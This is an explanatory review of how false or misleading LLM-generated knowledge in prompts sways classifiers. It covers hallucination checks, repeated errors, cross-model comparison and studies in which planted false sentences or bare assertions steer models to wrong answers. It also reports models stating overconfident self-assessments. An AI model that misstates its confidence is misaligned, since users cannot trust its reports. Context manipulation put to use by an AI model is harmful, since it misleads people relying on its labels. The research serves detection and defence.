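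The more careful method is to test whether each answer implies the other. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a language model trained to judge implication, and grouped two answers together only if each implied the other. The test handles answers in different units correctly if the model can convert them. It also separates a short answer from a longer one that adds the lower cutoff for pregnancy, because the short answer doesn't imply the addition. The two don't contradict each other, but the difference matters in a prompt because only the longer one gives the classifier the right cutoff for pregnant patients.

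The number of labels a contradiction changes depends on how many items lie between the competing values. In the hospital example, those items are the 150 women with haemoglobin from 12 up to 13 g/dL.

If the generator writes a new note for each record, and seven in ten notes give a threshold of 12, two give 13 and one gives 11, about 30 of the 150 women get the false threshold of 13 and a wrong label. Two women with the same reading of 12.4 can get opposite labels. If the generator instead writes one definition for everyone, there is a 20% chance that all 150 labels are wrong. These figures assume that the classifier always applies the threshold in its prompt. Ganesh, Meng, Zhou and their colleagues measured how much models' answers vary but didn't paste those answers into a classifier's prompt, so their percentages don't measure how many labels would change.

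### Comparing an answer with fresh ones

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, tests a text against other texts by the same model. As Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenHalDet*, it checks whether independently sampled responses support or contradict the main one. The user keeps the generator's draft and sends the same request N more times, each in a new conversation. A program, which may be another call to a language model, then takes each sentence of the draft and compares it with each fresh response. One way to score sentence i is

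S_i = (1/N) · Σ x_in, for n = 1, …, N

where x_in is 0 if response n supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it, and ½ if it does neither. If the hospital's draft gives 13 g/dL and ten fresh answers split into seven of 12, two of 13 and one of 11, then eight of the ten contradict the draft and the score is 0.8. A draft with the correct threshold would score 0.3.

The score applies only to sentences in the draft, so it can't reveal an omission. If the draft leaves out WHO's adjustment for altitude, every sentence in it may still receive full support. To find the gap, the user would have to look for claims in the fresh responses that the draft lacks, which works only if at least one of them mentions altitude.

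*Semantic entropy* measures how divided the model is on a question, whichever answer ended up in the draft. The user collects several answers, groups them by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c, and the sum covers all groups. For the split of 7, 2 and 1,

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

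The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Some versions of the method, including the one in *HACK*, use the model's probabilities instead of counts, but a chat window doesn't show these probabilities.

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. If seven of the answers had been 13 and two had been 12, the entropy would still be 0.80, even though the most common answer would be wrong. Ten answers of 13 give an entropy of 0, as do ten answers of 12.

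Three answers may be too few to show that a model's error varies. If a model gives the same wrong threshold 90% of the time, three answers have a 27% chance of including a different threshold (1 − 0.9³), ten have a 65% chance and fifteen a 79% chance. Ten extra requests are easy to make for a single definition shared by every record, but 1,000 separate notes would need 10,000 extra requests, plus the comparisons.

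Li and colleagues compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, ranging from trivia to summaries and computer code, with open Llama and Qwen models. How well a method worked depended on both the task and the model, so a detection rate from a trivia test is weak evidence of how well the method would work on paragraphs of medical or legal knowledge. Collecting the material to compare often used most of the resources.

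### Asking the model about its own answer

Asking the model how confident it is takes less computation. The confidence it states is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested this on 15 leading models with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 90% costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports the odds of a guess.

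Small models' stated confidence is even less reliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *Know2Guess*, the five open models at or near the top in reliability had average gaps of 42 to 57 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

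A recent version of ChatGPT was overconfident on a different kind of task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry, then try to resolve them. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and it resolved 10.3%. Predicting success on unsolved mathematics is much harder than judging one's memory of a blood test threshold, so the size of that gap probably doesn't apply to thresholds. Still, a stated confidence of 95% in a threshold gives the hospital little reason to skip other checks.

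*Chain-of-verification* replaces the general question about confidence with specific ones. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the draft's claims, answers each one separately, and rewrites the draft to fit the answers. For the hospital's draft, the questions might be "What is WHO's haemoglobin cutoff for anaemia in men?" and "Does a non-pregnant woman with 12.4 g/dL have anaemia?" If the model answers 13 to the first and "no" to the second, those answers contradict the draft's claim that 13 is the women's threshold, and the model can correct it in the revision.

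The questions should go into a new conversation, without the draft, because a false draft that stays in view could mislead the model when it checks itself. False answers in the prompt had a similar effect in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), which gave three open models questions that they had previously answered correctly every time. Gemma-2-9B got 8% of those in the Natural Questions set wrong when the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful, and 24% wrong when it began with three false answers to other questions.

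Asking separate questions helps only if the model can produce the right fact in some form. A model that mixed up the men's and women's thresholds throughout its training would answer every question about them consistently but wrongly.

### Wrong answers that repeat

Detection results are usually reported as AUROC, the chance that a check gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect check scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Tan and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for errors that vary and errors that repeat. They collected 16 answers to each question from four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral) and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of school science questions.

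| Check | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| The model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The result for semantic entropy is nearly inevitable, because an answer that never changes has the lowest possible entropy and so can't look riskier than a correct one. Darshan and colleagues point out this circularity in their own results, where disagreement between answers scored 0.80–0.96 on varying errors and 0.34–0.55 on repeated ones. When they measured variation in the full responses instead of the extracted answers, using the same two groups of errors, the gap shrank to 0.13–0.29 for differences in wording but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The lower row of the table supports the same conclusion, because that check doesn't compare answers with each other.

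Models often give the same wrong answer when asked a question again. In Darshan and colleagues' tests, at least two of three attempts gave the same wrong answer for 59–77% of the questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and 62–67% of those that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong, but only 16–30% for Dream 7B. Asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" three times, though Noto is a footballer.

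Tan and colleagues tested Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion on SciQ. The larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this trend continued in later models, repeated sampling would miss a larger share of the remaining errors. The largest models tested date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

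Ganesh and colleagues argue that detection methods measure consistency rather than correctness. Their figures support a weaker claim, because they show that consistency is evidence of correctness. Across 16 models, scores from a method based on SelfCheckGPT differed significantly between right and wrong answers on two of three datasets. On one of these, Wiki-FACTOR, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly (p = 0.001) than stable answers from unstable ones (p = 0.058). How good this evidence is depends on how many of a model's errors repeat.

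Some repeated errors concern facts that the model can state correctly. Simhi and colleagues measured how certain the model was of answers that became wrong under a new prompt, using the probability of the first word, the gap between that probability and the next most likely word's, or semantic entropy. They set the threshold for certainty where it best separated wrong answers from right ones, but 9–43% of the wrong answers still counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. This also happened in models trained to follow instructions and in the larger Gemma-2-27B.

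By design, at least one wording had produced the right answer to each of these questions. Asking in ten different ways may therefore produce the correct answer at least once, even if repeating an identical request ten times gives the same error each time. The chance is limited, because errors made with high certainty tend to recur under different prompts. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by the first word's probability, the sets of high-certainty errors under two different prompts overlapped by 26–41%, compared with 5–14% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

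Rewording helps less when the model lacks the fact, which may be true of the 64% of Natural Questions that Llama-3.1-8B failed on all six attempts. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a question about treating a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer when the options were reordered, but Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. Shuffling the options would therefore have exposed only Llama3-8B's error.

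### Asking a second model

A second model can expose a repeated error if it doesn't make the same one. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reports that checks based on one model's own consistency are already close to the best result possible with that information alone. It therefore adds the disagreement between two models, in a weighted average:

risk = (1 − λ) · disagreement within the first model + λ · disagreement between the two models

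The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. This combination improved detection and needs only the models' answers, so it also works with ChatGPT. If one model answers 13 g/dL ten times and another answers 12 g/dL ten times, there is no disagreement within the first model but complete disagreement between the two. The hospital can't learn from this comparison which model is right, but it can see that it needs to look up the threshold.

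The second model's answer shouldn't simply replace the first's, because it may be wrong too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models wrote out their own answers, as a generator does, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness.

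The comparison fails when both models make the same error, but Tan and colleagues found few such cases. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions for which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer all 16 times. They also trained a detector on the internal activity of a second model as it read the first model's answer. For repeated errors by Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, this raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83 when the detector was trained on a different dataset. A larger second model from another family seemed to help most. ChatGPT's users can't see its internal activity, but they can have an open model read its answers.

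Published figures on shared errors can look contradictory because they measure different things. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), which used language models to label text, defines two separate quantities:

error overlap = items both models get wrong / items at least one gets wrong

same-wrong rate = items both get wrong with the same label / items both get wrong

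A same-wrong rate leaves out every error that only one model makes. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 facts wrong, are both wrong on 20, and give the same wrong answer to 17 of those. Their same-wrong rate is 85%, close to the Colombian figure, but comparing their answers would still expose 83 of the first model's 100 errors. Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, the share of one model's repeated errors that another repeats, is closer to what someone checking a generator needs to know, although it comes from a single pair of older models and general knowledge questions.

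The choice of the second model makes a large difference. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair answered wrongly, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair.

Related models are a poor choice for checking each other's answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two Llama models, one of them built on a relative of the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee different errors either, since a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so pairing the two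 best models may provide less of a check than their scores suggest.

In *HACK*, by contrast, the questions that two models got wrong despite knowing the answer overlapped by only 9–16%. A second model is therefore most likely to catch this kind of error. It is less likely to catch an error that both models learned from the same sources, such as a threshold that textbooks printed for fifteen years before WHO changed it. The two models would then agree, and only checking the current guideline would show that both are wrong.

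## Why a classifier follows false text in its prompt

Asking again and asking a second model will miss some false thresholds, which then end up in the classifier's prompt. The classifier could still ignore them. A model trained on WHO's guideline may well answer "12 g/dL" when asked directly. If the prompt gives 13, that figure conflicts with the classifier's parametric knowledge, and it has to label a woman with 12.4 g/dL by one figure or the other.

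Going with the supplied text is often sensible, since the user may have a newer guideline than any in the training text. How sensible it is depends on how sure the classifier is of its own figure and how far it trusts the prompt. Suppose it gives 12 a probability of 80% and 13 the other 20%, and treats statements in its prompt as correct 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of 13 after reading "13" is

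(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

If the classifier relied on the prompt only 70% of the time, the result would be 0.37 and it would stay with 12. Language models may not weigh text this way, but experiments suggest that both quantities matter.

The calculation treats the prompt as independent evidence, but elicited knowledge often isn't. If the same model generates the knowledge and classifies with it, the "13" came from the same memory that gave 13 a probability of 20%, so reading it back shouldn't raise that probability. A classifier that gives it as much weight as a guideline still raises the probability to 83%. Writing out a claim can help a model use it, as GPT-3's gains from its own statements showed, but doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

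### Statements that changed an answer

Liu and colleagues had two language-processing experts rate up to 50 generated statements from each of two test sets, the number questions and the school science questions. Each rated statement had changed the T5 classifier's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The experts didn't know which way the answer had changed, and their agreement was moderate.

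They judged 83% of the statements factually correct, 72% helpful, and 13% harmful, meaning that the statement supported a wrong answer or contradicted the right one. Of the statements that had corrected the classifier, they judged 93% helpful. Of those that had misled it, they judged 39% harmful and 21% helpful, and the other 40% or so seemed neutral. Of the statements that were both harmful and misleading, 86% were non-factual.

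Multiplying the last two results (0.39 × 0.86) gives about 0.34, so only about a third of the misleading statements were false in a way that visibly pointed to the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that making the statements more factual would help, and it clearly would for that third. But some of the others were true and seemed helpful, yet still turned a right answer into a wrong one, so fact-checking would not catch them. These shares are rough because the sample was small.

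The rule for combining statements keeps only the answer with the highest probability, so one false note can outweigh many true ones. Suppose the generator writes ten notes for the woman with 12.4 g/dL. Nine give the threshold as 12, and with each of these the classifier gives "no anaemia" a probability of 93%. The tenth gives the threshold as 13, and with it the classifier gives "anaemia" a probability of 97%. The rule therefore selects "anaemia", although averaging over the ten notes would have given "no anaemia" a probability of 84%.

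Adding notes makes such an outlier more likely. On the school science questions, accuracy stopped rising at 20 statements and then began to fall, perhaps because the extra statements were noisier. However, the statements the rule selected were slightly more factual than those it passed over, so it doesn't favour false statements in general.

### Generated text against retrieved text

A user might try to protect the classifier by adding a passage from a reliable source. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested what models do when a retrieved passage and a generated one conflict. For each question, they took the top Wikipedia passage from a search program and had a model write another of about the same length, roughly 100 words. They kept only the questions for which exactly one of the two passages, used alone, led to the right answer. Then they gave the model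 both passages in random order.

In one test, GPT-4 answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset using both a passage it had generated and a retrieved passage. It answered 91.3% correctly when only the generated passage was right, but 17.7% when only the retrieved passage was right, even though it had answered all the questions in this second group correctly with the retrieved passage alone. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models also favored generated passages. This preference extended to passages written by other models but was usually strongest for a model's own.

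GPT-3.5 usually followed a generated passage even when it contradicted the model's own unaided answer. The researchers selected questions on which the generated passage, the retrieved passage and the unaided answer all differed. The model gave the generated passage's answer 67.8% of the time, the retrieved passage's 12.9%, and its own unaided answer 0.9%. Agreement with what the model already believes therefore can't be the main reason it follows generated text. But only the retrieved passage was right on these questions, so the unaided answers were wrong too, and the test can't show how well a model holds on to a correct answer that it knows.

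Two other explanations had more support. One is that generated passages resemble the question more closely, because the model writes them to answer it. On TriviaQA, their average word overlap with the question was 0.37, compared with 0.18 for retrieved passages, and the preference for generated passages was stronger where this gap was wider. The researchers couldn't get models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it, so this evidence is correlational.

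They could test completeness directly. Search programs usually cut articles into pieces of fixed length, which may break off before the point is made, while a generated passage is complete. The researchers had the models write longer passages and cut those too. They measured the preference as

(g − r) / (g + r)

where g is the share of answers that match the generated passage and r the share that match the retrieved one. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, cutting the generated passages at the end of a sentence lowered this index from 0.75 to 0.49. Cutting them mid-sentence lowered it only slightly further, to 0.48, so unfinished content mattered much more than unfinished sentences. Even at 0.49, GPT-3.5 chose the generated answer about three times as often as the retrieved one.

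Elicited knowledge tends to have both properties, because the generator writes a complete text in the vocabulary of the task. It is less clear whether models also favour text because a model wrote it. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 paraphrase passages written by people, then put true or false answers into both versions. When the models answered questions from these passages, they showed no overall preference for their own wording. Factual accuracy had more influence, even on questions that the models couldn't answer unaided.

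The two findings fit together if models respond to what a passage contains and how directly it answers the question, whoever wrote it. A paraphrase keeps the original's content, unlike a passage written from scratch. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) calls the earlier evidence mixed and supports this reading. It compared different ways of rewriting or shortening the same retrieved documents, some of which used a language model. Accuracy depended on how much of the text containing the answer survived. On three of the models tested, methods that kept as much of this text as a language model's summary came within 1 to 2 points of the summary's accuracy. GPT-4's 17.7% is therefore best read as a result for a 2023 model with one kind of search passage, and as a poor estimate for current models.

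### False text and true text about something else

In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model can answer correctly on its own. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an "insufficient information" option, and three short texts to go with each question. One question type asks for a state's minimum wage on a given date. California's was $9 on 1 January 2015 and $10 a year later. For a question about 2015, the correct text gives $9 for 2015, the out-of-scope text gives $10 for 2016, and the false text gives $10 for 2015. The out-of-scope and false texts support the same wrong answer, which the researchers call the lure.

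The study tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only the questions that each model had answered correctly when given no text. The table shows how often the models switched to the lure.

| Text in the prompt | Out-of-scope text | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading text alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct text first, then misleading text | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading text first, then correct text | 1.4% | 38.1% |

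Adding the correct text nearly eliminated the effect of out-of-scope text, since the two don't contradict each other. It cut the effect of false text to 21.0%, averaged over both orders of the texts. The large difference between orders may have more than one cause, because both texts came after the question, so the first text was also the nearest to it.

Some of the models' correct answers were probably guesses. On a subset of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues shuffled the options and kept only the questions that a model got right in all three orders. On those questions, the switch rate fell from 71.1% to 55.3% for false text and from 27.7% to 18.4% for out-of-scope text. Models therefore switched less often when their knowledge was firmer, as the calculation with Bayes' rule would suggest, but false text still changed more than half of their answers.

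Out-of-scope text misled the models partly because they failed to notice that it didn't apply to the question. When asked in a separate request whether each text applied, the models rejected only 62.4% of the out-of-scope texts. Even when a model had judged an out-of-scope text inapplicable, it still chose the lure 20.3% of the time. OLMo 2 13B raised the averages considerably. It followed out-of-scope text on 72.8% of questions, compared with an average of 20.6% for the other five models.

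Every out-of-scope text in this test stated the year, place or entity it was about, but elicited knowledge often doesn't. If the hospital's generator writes "anaemia in men means haemoglobin below 13 g/dL", the classifier can detect that the definition doesn't apply to a female patient. If the generator omits "in men", the classifier has no mismatch to detect, and the definition works like a false statement about women. The 29.3% is therefore probably too low for generated definitions that omit their qualifiers.

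*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to classification, with "yes" and "no" as the only labels. It used 81 health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, and 920 pairs of web pages that gave opposite answers. The pages averaged more than 2,300 words. One of the models, Meditron3-8B, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra medical training. Accuracy for four of the eight models is given below.

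| Pages in the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Meditron3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 77.9% | 82.4% |
| Correct page | 97.5% | 95.5% | 70.0% | 91.1% |
| Incorrect page | 64.5% | 42.3% | 37.8% | 60.8% |
| Both, correct page first | 94.5% | 83.3% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 81.1% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 79.8% |

The right answer was "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten all four models when they had only the incorrect page. Part of the drop in accuracy came from the models following the prompt's instruction to answer from the supplied text. Many classification prompts have similar instructions, such as "use the definitions below". GPT-4o did much better with the correct page first, but the order made little difference to Meditron3-8B, and two of the smaller models did better with the correct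 page last.

The models' confidence wasn't a reliable way to detect incorrect text. Llama-3.1-8B stayed highly confident with correct, incorrect and contradictory pages. When asked whether mobile phones cause cancer, it gave "no" a probability of 0.72 without a page and "yes" a probability of 0.87 with an incorrect page. A rule that keeps the most confident answer would have chosen the one based on the incorrect page. Meditron3-8B was generally less confident with incorrect pages, so for some models a drop in confidence may help identify them.

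### Where the text seems to come from

The wording of a false statement and its apparent source also affect how often models accept it. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 10,932 medical questions with seven models, four of them at two reasoning settings. To each question they added one misleading sentence, typically a false threshold, an invented exception to a treatment rule or a wrong reading of a symptom. These sentences are close to false elicited knowledge because a chat model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote most of them, but they were deliberately false.

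When the prompt included a sentence supporting a wrong option, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models wrongly answered 51.5% of the questions they had previously got right. Most of these new errors matched the option the sentence supported. This error rate was 69.5% when the sentence cited an authority such as a guideline, 65.2% when it stated the claim with no source, and 18.5% when it presented the claim as a patient's belief. A false definition from a chat model usually reads like a guideline or a plain statement of fact, the two forms that caused the most errors.

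The models lost 64.1% of their right answers when given invented exceptions, 60.9% when given false thresholds, and 20.9% when given irrelevant clinical details. Irrelevant details may have done less harm partly because they were more often attributed to patients. In the medical reasoning questions, which make up most of the benchmark, 787 of the 952 sentences with irrelevant details were attributed to patients, compared with 283 of the 1,200 with false thresholds. Medical reviewers checked 89 items and found that the original answer clearly remained correct in 84.3% of them, so a few of the models' errors may have been defensible.

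A second test gave the models a true sentence for the right option and a misleading one for every wrong option. Average accuracy barely changed, at 70.5%, but the models now got 18.7% of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong. On the expert-level questions, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 56.3%, even though the models lost 25.5% of their right answers. For every hundred of these questions, about 12 answers changed from right to wrong and about 20 from wrong to right.

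Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared these fabricated claims with bare assertions, such as "The correct answer is D," on 8,627 of the same questions. For each question, both sentences pointed to the same wrong option. GPT-5.4 chose that option 5% of the time with no added sentence, 21% with the fabricated claim and 49% with the bare assertion. Two open models were easier to mislead, and the bare assertion again had more effect than the fabricated claim. It raised the rate from 43% to 62% for gpt-oss-120b and from 63% to 73% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

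The source also mattered for bare assertions. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 points more often than usual when the assertion cited a clinical guideline, 53 points more often when it had no source, and 4 points more often when it came from a patient. A generator that writes a note for each record should therefore not name a label. "This patient has anaemia" is likely to influence the classifier more than a false remark about haemoglobin, and it contains nothing the classifier can check.

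The size of these effects depends on the set-up. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning lost 36.1% of its right answers in Zhou and colleagues' test. It lost only 19.3% in Linzmayer and Elhadad's test, which used the same kind of fabricated claims but a different prompt and fewer question sets. Some answers also change by chance. When the DeepSeek model answered a sample of questions again with no misleading sentence, 20.5% of its right answers became wrong, although only 5.2% moved to the option the misleading sentences would have supported. Studies that count harmful flips therefore need a similar repeat run to see how many would have happened anyway.

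Doctors' opinions can also mislead a model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. The models listed possible diagnoses first on their own, then with a clinician's list and an instruction to do their own analysis. When an expert's list included the right diagnosis, the models were 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it, partly because they could copy it. A misleading list that left it out made them 5.4 points less likely to include it. The drop ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

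The misleading lists were incomplete and didn't directly rule out the right diagnosis, which may be why the average effect was modest. An elicited description that leaves out one sign of a disease is similar. When the clinician argued openly for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time if the argument gave reasons and 16.5% if it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched more often when the argument gave no reasons (73.9%) than when it did (42.9%).

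GPT-5's result and Linzmayer and Elhadad's finding that bare assertions are stronger than evidence come from different comparisons, so they may not conflict. Lopez and colleagues added reasons to an explicit claim about the diagnosis, while Linzmayer and Elhadad replaced the claim with evidence that didn't name an answer. Their bare assertions may have been stronger more because they named the answer than because they lacked reasons. Whether adding reasons to a claim increases its effect seems to depend on the model.

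### Errors repeated from earlier in the conversation

Some users ask a model for a definition and then ask it to label items in the same conversation, so the definition is part of the model's own earlier output. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into a conversation, either as the model's own earlier replies or as suggestions from the user, and then asked the question again.

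GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 43 questions about shapes and space. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when a wrong answer appeared as the model's own and 39% when the user suggested it. Moving a false definition from the model's earlier reply to the user's message therefore offers little protection, but leaving it out of the conversation would help. A model's unaided performance on a question also poorly predicted whether it would resist the wrong answer.

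Repetition made the effect worse. In three small open models, accuracy fell by 10–42% after one earlier mistake and by 24–62% after five. On difficult science questions, Gemma 2 2B's wrong answers matched the planted mistake 45% of the time after two repetitions and 98% after ten. Nam and colleagues picked those mistakes at random from the wrong options, so the model's existing tendency to make certain errors doesn't explain the matches. A false threshold repeated in a definition, a list of features and several solved examples could have a similar cumulative effect, though the study repeated whole answers and didn't test background knowledge.

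The models' answers also became more uniform. When Gemma 2 9B answered each question 50 times, the entropy of its answers fell from 0.86 bits to 0.20 after five repetitions of a mistake. After ten repetitions the entropy was 0, meaning the model gave the same answer to a given question every time. This is another reason to run consistency checks in a new conversation.

### What more reasoning and warnings change

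More reasoning before the answer helps only some models notice a false premise. In Zhou and colleagues' medical tests, moving from no reasoning to medium reasoning cut GPT-5.4's loss of right answers from 39.6% to 36.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by a similar amount. With more reasoning, the loss rose slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 61.7% to 65.0%, and much more for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 37.5% to 54.0%, even though Flash-Lite's accuracy on the original questions improved. These results suggest that a model can reason carefully and still rely on a false threshold.

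Reasoning can also make a model resist true statements. In a study by Lopez and colleagues, when a clinician argued for a wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 kept its correct one 54.3% of the time without reasoning and 93.8% with it. But when GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, GPT-5 switched to it 86.4% of the time without reasoning and as little as 26.3% with it. When elicited knowledge is added to a prompt, reasoning therefore prevents some harmful changes of answer, but also some helpful ones.

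Warnings involve a similar trade-off. Wang and colleagues told their models to answer only from text that applied to the question, not to correct that text from outside knowledge, and to choose "insufficient information" if no text applied or the texts conflicted. When the prompt contained only out-of-scope text, this instruction cut lure answers from 29.3% to 15.1%, but it also raised abstentions from 12.2% to 77.9% and cut correct answers from 56.8% to 7.0%. Even with only the correct text in the prompt, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. A classifier with a fixed list of labels usually cannot abstain, so such an instruction would lose its main effect unless the user added an "unclear" label and had someone review those items.

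The instruction did little when false text appeared on its own, and models still chose the lure 69.4% of the time. In doing so they followed the instruction, because the false text applied to the question and they had been told not to correct it. A prompt that tells a classifier to rely strictly on the supplied definitions likewise tells it to follow any that are false.

A plainer warning worked somewhat better in medicine. Zhou and colleagues told three models that the added text might be false, outdated or irrelevant, which reduced the loss of right answers by 10 to 14 percentage points. Web search helped Gemini 3.1 Pro more, reducing the loss from 81.5% to 16.1% on a set of very hard questions, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% of its right answers with search.

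The most useful warning for elicited knowledge may be an honest statement of doubt. Lopez and colleagues prefaced the clinician's list with a remark that the clinician was unsure of their reasoning. In the three models they tested, this restored the correct diagnoses that misleading lists had removed and kept the benefit of expert lists. In the calculation at the start, the remark lowers the classifier's trust in the text without telling it to disregard the text. A user could similarly introduce a definition as "written by a chat model and not checked". The experiments had models list diagnoses, so they did not test whether this would work as well for labels.

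### From answers to labels

These are all question-answering or diagnosis tests, and many use models that are easier to mislead than the best current ones. Wang and colleagues used open models with up to 32 billion parameters and switched off reasoning mode in the three Qwen3 models. Six of the eight models Zhang and colleagues tested had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Nam and colleagues mainly used models with 2 to 9 billion in their tests of repeated mistakes. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* and Chen and colleagues used models from 2023. The medical tests with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the best guide to recent models, although OpenAI and Google have both since released a newer generation.

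Each false statement in the tests also bore directly on the question that followed, whereas a false definition affects only some of the items. The hospital example would have 110 harmful flips only if the classifier followed the false threshold every time. If it followed the threshold 75% of the time, the average for false text in Wang and colleagues' test, there would be about 83. At 20%, close to GPT-5.4's rate with fabricated medical claims, there would be 22.

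There would also be fewer helpful flips. If the classifier were equally likely to follow the threshold for the 60 anaemic women it had missed, it would correct 45 of them at a 75% rate and 12 at a 20% rate. Accuracy would then fall by 3.8 points at the 75% rate and 1 point at the 20% rate, compared with 5 points if it always followed the threshold.

Actual rates could be higher or lower. Wang and colleagues counted only questions that the models could already answer, but people mostly ask for domain knowledge when they expect the classifier to lack it. Rates could be higher in those cases, because a classifier without the correct figure has nothing to compare a false one with. However, a patient's record may contain other evidence that lowers the rate, such as a doctor's note that her blood count is normal, while a question about a threshold contains none. Only experiments on labelling tasks,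 such as stance detection (deciding whether a text is for or against something), can show which of these matters more.

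## When background information pushes labels the wrong way

Stance detection usually means labelling a text as favouring, opposing or neutral towards a target such as a politician or a policy. Background information should help, because posts often leave out what their readers already know. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MSME*, give the example of a post that complains about someone with three homes and a book deal ranting about the rich. A model that doesn't connect this to Bernie Sanders, the American senator who wants higher taxes on the wealthy, labels the post neutral towards him. With background on his views, it can label the post as opposing him.

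Background information can also mislead a classifier even when it is true. A stance label depends on what the post's author thinks, unlike a label decided by a rule that includes a haemoglobin threshold. A true text about face masks will probably mention that they reduce infections, which reads as an argument for wearing them. If the classifier attributes that view to the post's author, it will label some anti-mask posts as favourable.

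### Wikipedia text and eight language models

Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, tested this with retrieved text. They used tweets about 12 targets from three standard datasets: COVID-19-Stance (Anthony Fauci, face masks, school closures and stay-at-home orders), P-Stance (Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders) and SemEval 2016 (atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and abortion). The eight classifiers were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and six open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

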